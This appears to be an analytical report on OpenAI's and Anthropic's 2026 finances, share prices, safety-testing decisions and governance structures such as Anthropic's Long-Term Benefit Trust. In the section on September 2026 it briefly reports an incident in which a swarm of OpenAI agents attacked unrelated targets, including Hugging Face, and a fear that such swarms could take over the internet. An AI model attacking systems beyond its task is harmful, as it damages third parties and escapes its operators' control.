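OpenAI depends much more on new money from investors. *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter. Its adjusted operating margin was minus 109%, so it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, or $10.9 billion.

OpenAI's second-quarter margin was minus 150%, on revenue of about $6.7 billion. Its loss therefore shrank relative to revenue but rose by almost $1 billion. Landymore gives a larger operating loss for the quarter, $13.5 billion. Adjusted figures usually exclude share-based pay and some one-off costs, which may explain the difference.

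OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion two months later, nearly 20% below the company's internal target. People familiar with the company mainly blamed a muted response to its newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by combining income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage.

Quarterly revenue can rise even if annualised revenue stays flat. If annualised revenue held at $50 billion, OpenAI would earn $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, because its revenue was still climbing during the summer. If its costs stayed at $20.9 billion a quarter, its loss would fall to $8.4 billion. It would need annualised revenue of about $84 billion to cover those costs.

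According to Landymore, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. That sum would cover about seven months of losses at $8.4 billion a quarter. An OpenAI spokesman said that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that cybersecurity offered new opportunities.

OpenAI has not published a share prospectus, so outsiders cannot break down its commitments as they can Anthropic's. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but some of the deals the company had announced by then were non-binding.

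### How long chips stay useful

Chips can run for many years, but they may stop earning enough to justify the space and power they occupy. If rents fell exactly in line with the 49% yearly gain in chips' performance per dollar, a chip that earned $100 in its first year would earn:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $100 | $67 | $45 | $30 | $20 | $14 |

The owner would collect 77% of the six-year total in the first three years. A company that depreciates its servers evenly over six years, as Alphabet does, counts only half of their cost as an expense in that time. Its reported profits would be too high early on and too low later. Critics who say hyperscalers understate their costs are making this argument, which is strongest while the companies are growing quickly, because most of their servers are then new.

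So far rents have not fallen like this. The H100 dates from 2022, yet its rental price rose in early 2026. Customers who cannot get enough new chips pay well for old ones.

Chip life therefore depends partly on demand. If demand stays strong, old chips keep earning revenue and a six-year life looks prudent. If demand weakens, revenue and the chips' useful life fall together. The table of revenue requirements changes one assumption at a time, so it understates how bad a slump could be.

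The buildings and power supplies last longer than the chips, but the contracts for them create a different risk. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom's financing vehicle for five years, but some of its power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, with yearly price increases. Under some of them, Anthropic also pays for the gas that generates the electricity, with no cap on the price. Global Data Center Hub points out that lenders can fall back on the chips if a chip lease fails, but a gas plant built for Anthropic's data centres has no comparable fallback. The plant's owner depends on Anthropic being able to pay for two decades, during which Anthropic will probably replace its chips several times.

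### Whether use grows faster than prices fall

A lab's revenue is the price of its service multiplied by how much customers use, so if the price halves, use has to double to keep revenue level. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by 47% a quarter. On this view, that is alarming, because to keep its revenue from customers who want only that level of performance, a lab would have to sell them 89% more every quarter.

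Anthropic's accounts show a much smaller effect. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Greater use added about ten times that amount, so revenue still rose by 47%. Without the cuts and discounts, it would have risen by 52%.

The two figures are compatible because most of Anthropic's customers move to newer models rather than keep buying the same level of performance. The newer models cost about as much as the old ones did at launch, which protects revenue as long as customers think each new model is worth the price.

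AI revenue growth can stop quickly. In the autumn, OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after rising by nearly half in one quarter, apparently mainly because customers were indifferent to a new model. This is only one episode, and the explanation comes from unnamed insiders, but it suggests that the boom depends on a steady supply of models that people want to buy, and that a lab with large fixed bills will feel the most pressure to release such a model when its latest one has disappointed.

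Cheaper AI could bring in customers who could not afford it before, as the Jevons paradox predicts. That would help the owners of data centres more than any one lab. If open-weight models took over most routine work, the chips would stay in use, but OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the revenue they plan to pay for them with.

### How few customers stand behind the contracts

Anthropic's revenue comes from a large number of businesses. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent over $10 million. Customers from a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold. Losing any single customer would do little damage, but businesses that have increased their use so quickly could also reduce it quickly.

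The cloud companies' contracts are far more concentrated. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon equals 19% of AWS's $578 billion backlog, and its $44.9 billion commitment to Microsoft equals 7% of the $677 billion that Microsoft's business customers have signed for. OpenAI is also a very large customer of both companies. The backlogs therefore depend heavily on the plans of two labs, which makes them weaker evidence of demand from the whole economy than they appear.

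Anthropic owes its minimum payments only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so they are a less firm floor under the cloud companies' backlogs than Sean describes. The value of the contracts also depends on whether the labs can pay. Anthropic can currently pay for most of its compute out of revenue. OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, so much of what it pays cloud companies comes from investors, some of whom are also its suppliers.

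The critics' best argument is that backlogs and chip sales can keep rising for as long as investors fund the labs, even if final customers spend less than the labs expect. Revenue from those customers is a better guide to whether the investment will pay off. In autumn 2026, it was growing quickly at one of the two labs and had stalled at the other.

### The share-price falls of late 2026

Shares in AI companies fell several times between October and December 2026. After Alphabet's record fall on 29 October, the worst day was 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% to 24,315. The Next Web put the index about 12% below its October record. The Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a wipeout among companies tied to building AI data centres. An index of chip makers' shares lost about a quarter of its value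 over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St.

On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.4%, to 24,187, slightly below its 5 November close. 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026) reports that the chip index fell 6.4% that day. Nvidia lost 7.8%.

These falls show that investors now expect less profit from building and supplying data centres, or want a higher return for the risk. Either way, companies that sell new shares to pay for construction raise less money per share.

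They are much weaker evidence about how much AI people will buy, because several other things happened at the same time. Reuters attributed November's fall partly to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors feared would slow construction. On 4 December, a day after senators questioned its chief executive, Nvidia confirmed that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly accounts after finding a serious weakness in its financial controls. That morning's employment figures were also unexpectedly weak.

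Interest rates probably played a part too. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate again within days. A $100 profit ten years from now is worth $61 today at a 5% discount rate, but only $56 at 6%. A rise of one percentage point can therefore cut the value of such profits by 9%, even if forecasts of AI revenue stay the same.

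A few days' trading in Anthropic's shares can settle little about whether the investment boom is overextended. In early November the company proposed a price of $70–78 a share. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, notes that this valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion some people had suggested weeks earlier. The company then sold the shares for $83, above its own range, and they began trading on 19 November. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) treated the listing as a test of investors' confidence in the whole industry.

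Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 IPO price five days after the listing. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that one analyst called this "the real price discovery", while the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive. The shares then rose for seven trading days in a row. On 4 December they gained more than 4% and reached a new high while most other AI shares were falling, according to 每日经济新闻.

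Investors were probably changing their minds about which companies will earn the money from AI. If they had lost faith in AI as a whole, they would have sold Anthropic as well. The worst news that day concerned OpenAI, and shares in Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

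## What the record shows about money and safety decisions

Financial pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic rose and fell several times between 2022 and 2026, so their past decisions might show whether they became less careful when the pressure was greatest. About a dozen of those decisions are public and have known dates. Critics cite some as proof that the labs put money ahead of caution, and the labs cite others to show the opposite, but almost every case has another plausible explanation.

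### Shorter testing in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. It moved much faster with GPT-4o in May 2024. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already set. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

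In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its most powerful models, where it had previously given them months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

The two reports are fairly good evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing to meet release dates. Most of the sources were unnamed, but the accounts agree, and OpenAI defended its faster process.

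But a shortage of cash is a poor explanation for the shorter testing, because OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion less than two weeks before the Financial Times report. Competition fits better, since OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. Some of the shortening may also have been reasonable, because GPT-4o was only slightly better with text than the previous model, so testers had less to discover.

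### Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known safety commitment, which was to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Amodei had earlier told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought the company's safety commitments had "held up pretty well".

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the old and new versions of the responsible scaling policy. They wrote it for the blog of GovAI, a research organisation, but the views are their own.

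| | Before 24 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable | It will delay dangerous development only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| If rivals have weaker safeguards | A footnote let Anthropic lower its own | Anthropic starts from a lower level and adds safeguards if rivals do, or if it is clearly ahead |
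| Protecting models from theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment, for a future level of capability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic was under considerable financial pressure, since its compute commitments at the end of 2025 were more than ten times its annualised revenue. A pause would have delayed new models while costs kept rising.

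Anthropic gave two main reasons for replacing its old policy. If it paused while others continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. With the second reason, Anthropic came close to conceding that cost could bias its judgement about risk.

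Money can't be the whole explanation, because the policy began to loosen before most of the contracts existed. The 2023 version let Anthropic relax its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, also allowed this if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic was a much smaller company then. In the same month as the 2026 rewrite, the company refused the Pentagon's terms and lost government business, so it was still willing to give up some revenue.

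Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy but became more positive as they studied the details. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and the risk reports also cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise that the company would not keep.

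They also point out that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. It would be hard to blame rivals for this omission, since the promise would have cost relatively little and didn't depend on other labs' actions.

### Warnings, new models and share filings in June 2026

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both labs published papers warning that AI was advancing faster than regulation. In the same two weeks, both also released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed confidential paperwork to sell shares. Around then, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of governments to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

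A company about to sell shares has a clear financial motive to show growing sales and a strong new product. But the labs were asking for rules that would bind everyone, and a lab can sincerely want such rules while refusing to slow down alone. US securities law also gives a company preparing to list a reason to publicise its risks. Cynics could add that a warning about a product's enormous power serves as advertising.

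One can infer little about safety from the timing alone. Showing that the listings affected it would require evidence that a lab shortened a test or ignored a result to release a model before filing. A government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, but this is weak evidence of inadequate testing, given the dispute over whether the model was working as intended.

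### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Several important decisions and reports came within three weeks:

- **1 September:** Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and cut one of its prices by 75%, according to 华尔街见闻.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which quickly became popular with businesses.
- **12 September:** Amodei published his call to slow down. On the same day, Fortune published an interview in which Sam Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026.
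- **18 September:** Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra.

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

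Critics saw commercial motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

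A leading lab can benefit from a slowdown that preserves its lead, and a lab that is falling behind can benefit from the time to catch up. By 12 September, Astra was overtaking Anthropic's models on some measures. Self-interest could explain Amodei's call for a slowdown whether Anthropic was ahead or behind, so the call is poor evidence of his motives. Anthropic's later actions are better evidence.

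### Why OpenAI did not list in 2026

Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", going public now would be ill-advised. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company". This implies that public shareholders would have made that work harder.

OpenAI already had a financial reason to delay going public. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, cites a New York Times report from June that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing. A major consideration was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after it went public and then tumbled. Markets were also unsettled, partly because of the war in Iran. OpenAI had therefore been considering a delay for nearly three months before Altman gave safety as the reason.

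If safety was the deciding reason OpenAI put off its listing, waiting may have cost it a lot of money. SpaceX raised $85 billion from its listing and Anthropic raised $81 billion, while by December OpenAI was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion private round. But waiting cost it much less if investors would have offered a poor price for its shares in 2026.

Staying private also did not slow OpenAI's models down. The company avoided quarterly reports to public shareholders and the disclosures that Anthropic had to make, but it still needed investors to cover its losses.

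### The model Anthropic considered releasing

*Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, a Reuters report (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026), relies on three unnamed sources. Some investors told Reuters they were re-evaluating Anthropic's position as the leading supplier of AI to businesses. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending that the expense company Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

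This is unusually direct evidence that a lab was thinking about investors and a rival's success while it discussed a release, but it does not show that Anthropic cut its testing. One source said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision, and Anthropic declined to comment. 华尔街见闻's retelling described a release ahead of schedule, but Wang and colleagues did not report that Anthropic had moved a date forward.

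Investors' concerns did not all favour a quick release, either. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic was also discussing how to balance spending on new models against profitability, because rising interest rates had made investors care more about when profits would arrive. Other investors saw no serious threat from Astra, since large companies are slow to change suppliers.

### What the labs had done by December

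Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new models. Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5.5 by October and announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in mid-November. It is unclear whether any of Anthropic's releases was the model Reuters had described.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 just under ten weeks after that. Its commercial releases therefore came slightly faster after Amodei's call to slow down, though two intervals between fairly small updates are weak evidence.

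The main steps towards slowing down came from Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had begun work inside the company. He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

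The delay was a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than it might sound. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes Amodei's footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover some, though far from all, of the lost time. The chips were also free for other work. If the model arrived six weeks late and would have raised revenue by 20%, as in the earlier illustration, the lost sales would be about $1.5 billion, less than 2% of what Anthropic had just raised from its listing.

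Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei argues a six-week training delay is substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that METR had recently found Anthropic improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that cut the time between generations of models from six months to three, for instance, a six-week delay would extend it to only four and a half months.

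Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait restricts research, not sales, so it costs little revenue directly.

The transfer of staff was probably a larger sacrifice. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people to safety and security indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. This second group equals over a quarter of the safety staff that Olson counted at all four labs combined.

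Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, which added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Some investors may have thought the delay made a disaster or strict regulation less likely. However, the shares had already been rising, and there were unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption. One day's trading can't show which of these caused the rise, but it is evidence against the idea that shareholders always dislike delay.

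Anthropic may have had several reasons for delaying the training when it did. The listing had relieved its need for money. The company had also faced strong criticism. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety said Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested on the day its shares began trading. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the listing, but the training had been due to start in November, so the company may have made the decision earlier.

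### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

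The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI was losing a lot of money at the time, but neither account shows that this influenced the decision. A company might dismiss people for sharing secrets whether or not it was profitable. It might also enforce its confidentiality rules selectively against critics to protect its reputation, legal position or sales. The messages to METR, the rules and OpenAI's treatment of other staff who shared similar information could help settle the dispute.

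### When labs held models back

Labs have also delayed or limited models when they could have sold them sooner. The Anthropic delay of November 2026 is one example, and there are at least four earlier ones:

| Decision | What the lab gave up | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept the first Claude private for about six months in 2022 | A chance to reach customers before ChatGPT | The market for chatbots was unproven |
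| OpenAI held GPT-4 for over six months, until March 2023 | Early sales of the best model available | No rival was close, and the product needed more work |
| OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, citing safety tests | Little revenue, since anyone could run the model for free | A strong new Chinese open-weight model had raised the standard |
| Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 | Sales of its most capable model | It was short of chips, and the model was expensive to run |

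Mythos Preview is the most important of these cases because Anthropic had a finished product that many customers wanted. The company was concerned about the model's hacking abilities, so it gave access to organisations that could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. About two months later, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale.

Anthropic kept its best model, Mythos, off general sale for most of the first half of 2026, yet its published figures imply that revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.5 billion in the second. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but paying customers were already hitting usage limits. If Anthropic had few chips to spare, selling Mythos would have meant selling less of something else.

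Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes acts well at substantial cost, but finds other decisions deeply disappointing. He points out that circumstances sometimes leave Anthropic little choice, in ways outsiders can't easily see.

All five delays came when the lab could afford them. OpenAI and Anthropic held back GPT-4 and the first Claude before chatbot competition was intense, and OpenAI's delayed open-weight model would have earned little. Anthropic limited Mythos while its revenue was more than doubling in a quarter, and delayed pretraining around the time of its $81 billion share sale. In these cases, no lab held back an important product while both short of cash and behind a rival. This pattern fits the view that financial pressure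 weakens caution, but five publicly known cases are too few to establish it.

### Why the cases cannot isolate the effect of money

Nobody knows what each lab would have done with different finances. Financial pressure also tends to coincide with other pressures, such as a rival's new model, that could lead to the same decision on their own.

Suppose that labs cut testing short in 70% of releases that closely follow a rival's, and in 20% of all others, whatever their finances. Rivals happen to release models more often when the labs are short of cash:

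| | Releases soon after a rival's | Other releases | Releases with shortened tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 releases when cash is short | 8 | 2 | 8 × 70% + 2 × 20% = 6 |
| 10 releases when cash is plentiful | 2 | 8 | 2 × 70% + 8 × 20% = 3 |

In this example, shortened tests are twice as common when cash is short, even though money has no effect on testing. Comparing only releases that followed a rival's would show that money was not the cause. But an actual lab with large bills may react more strongly to a rival, which would be a real effect of money.

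The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Labs announce their delays because caution looks good, while a skipped test usually becomes public only if somebody leaks it. Leaks may depend more on how unhappy the staff are than on how careless the company is. Safety decisions can also affect a lab's finances, rather than the reverse, because a lab that releases a popular model quickly will soon have more money.

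Most of the evidence about motives comes from people with something to gain, including executives with reason to attribute delays to safety and critics with reason to attribute releases to greed. A decision can also have more than one motive. OpenAI, for example, could have postponed its listing both because markets were poor and because Altman was worried about safety.

### What data could separate money from other causes

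The most useful record would be a log for every major model, with the date training finished, the planned and actual length of each test, any problems still open at release, and who approved the release. Researchers could compare these logs with each lab's cash, upcoming payments and rivals' releases. The planned length matters because a short test is not evidence of pressure if it was always meant to be short. Evaluators who work inside the labs could collect this information without publishing trade secrets.

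Delays in chip deliveries could provide a natural experiment on whether financial pressure shortens safety testing. Many of Anthropic's payments begin only when a supplier delivers the computing capacity, and construction delays usually have nothing to do with how safe a model is. If testing became shorter when payments began on schedule, but not when deliveries were late, money would be a likely cause. New chips can also make tests run faster, so researchers would have to measure the amount of testing as well as the number of days it took.

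The government's order of June 2026 could help measure the cost of delay. It took Anthropic's two best models off sale for 18 days for reasons unrelated to the company's finances. Daily sales figures would show how much revenue Anthropic lost, how many customers switched to its older models and how many came back. Those figures would replace some of the guesswork in the earlier estimates for a month's delay, although customers may react differently to a government ban than to a voluntary delay.

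Now that Anthropic is a public company, outsiders can also check whether its releases cluster just before quarterly results, and whether those releases are tested for less time than others. Release dates alone would not show that money influenced safety decisions, because companies often schedule launches around quarters for ordinary sales reasons.

If labs shortened tests in 60% of releases under financial pressure and 30% of others, such a study would need about 42 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Four labs that each released a major model every ten weeks would take about four years to produce those 84 releases. Records of past releases could shorten the wait, if the labs kept them and agreed to share them.

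## Whether company structures can protect safety decisions from investors

Anthropic and OpenAI both have structures meant to stop investors from forcing them to release a model they consider unsafe. Both are public benefit corporations, and at each a separate body with no ordinary investors chooses most or all of the directors. These arrangements prevent outside shareholders from voting down a delay. They offer less protection against pressure from lenders, suppliers and staff, or against a lab's own leaders if they put sales first.

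### What the law asks of directors

Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

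A board that delays a model for three months after reading a worrying safety report would probably pass that test, and it might well also pass if it released the model with extra monitoring instead.

The law does give directors of a public benefit corporation somewhat more freedom to be cautious. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost shareholders slightly more than it saved them but was worth far more to the world. These directors can openly choose that delay for the world's sake. Directors of an ordinary company would have to argue that it also served shareholders in the long run, although courts rarely second-guess such arguments.

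Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires them to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, so about 22,500 shares would have been enough. A safety charity or a fund that thinks Anthropic is too careful could afford that. Someone harmed by a model who owns no shares would have to rely on other laws.

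Courts have rarely tested the duty. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), in which shareholders challenged a financing deal at MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available. According to Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, the court ruled that directors of public benefit corporations have no such obligation. The shareholders lost because they had not alleged facts that would overcome the directors' protection under the statute.

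For an AI lab, the ruling matters most in a takeover, because the board could turn down the highest bidder if it thought that bidder would be careless. It has little bearing on decisions to delay a product, where directors already had wide discretion.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic describes five classes of shares in its S-1:

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits? | Votes |
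|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
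| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without weakening the founders' majority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains two limits on that majority. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so the other shareholders decide. The share also disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

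The trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its four members in autumn 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees appoint new members themselves and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds may be enough for choosing sensible directors, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

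The trust's majority has also been fragile in practice. When the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, in April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's directors now made up a majority of the board. One of those directors resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), reports that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie. Until the trust filled the seat, its directors could not outvote management on their own.

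### How the trust could lose its power

Anthropic has always allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be changed without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed the trust explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it, which they described as a safeguard for shareholders in case the trustees acted badly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could also use this provision to remove the trust's power when that power mattered most.

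Loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter of September 2026 and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the power to override the trustees has shifted from outside investors towards the people the trust is supposed to oversee, which would make the trust harder for investors to dismantle but easier for founders and employees.

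Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, says that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This would slow a hostile buyer. Even if the trust's share passed to someone with no interest in the company's mission, directors would have to follow the rules on public benefit.

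### Who could reverse a delay at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to delay a finished model's release by three months and investors object. He and his staff can order the delay themselves, but a majority of the board could overrule or replace him. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the S-1, the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The trust therefore cannot give orders about a release, but it could replace its four directors with people who would.

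Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) goes further and reports that the trust can stop company decisions. It would probably have to act through its directors. Loops notes that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust time to respond.

Ordinary shareholders can complain, sell their shares or sue, but they cannot reverse the delay. Lichtenberg quotes the S-1's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

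The structure is weaker if the chief executive wants to release a model early and safety staff object. The founders' voting majority does not help in that case, because the dispute does not involve outside investors. Four trust directors acting together could block the release, but they would have to learn of the problem and be willing to confront a founder. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which receives advance notice of new trustees. Stock-exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

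### How OpenAI's board lost control in 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The arm's "capped-profit" design let the first investors earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Such a high cap did little to reduce the desire for profit. Someone who had invested $10 million would still want OpenAI to earn as much as possible until the stake had paid out $1 billion. The nonprofit board's control was a more important protection, because the board's duty was to OpenAI's mission and not to investors.

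On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote but offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

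The episode is strong evidence that directors with full legal authority can lose to people who have no vote, if those people supply the computing, the money and the labour. It is not a clear case of investors overturning a safety decision, because the board had not given safety as its reason, and a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI later concluded that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Staff may also have backed Altman because they liked his leadership or because the board barely explained itself.

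### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring to this crisis. Investors also wanted a change. SoftBank, which led the 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, could cut the total to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This is probably the clearest example of investors without voting control helping to change a lab's structure.

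OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. As Fortune (2025) reported, it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on profits. In return for not opposing the plan, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained several conditions:

- The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors.
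- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).
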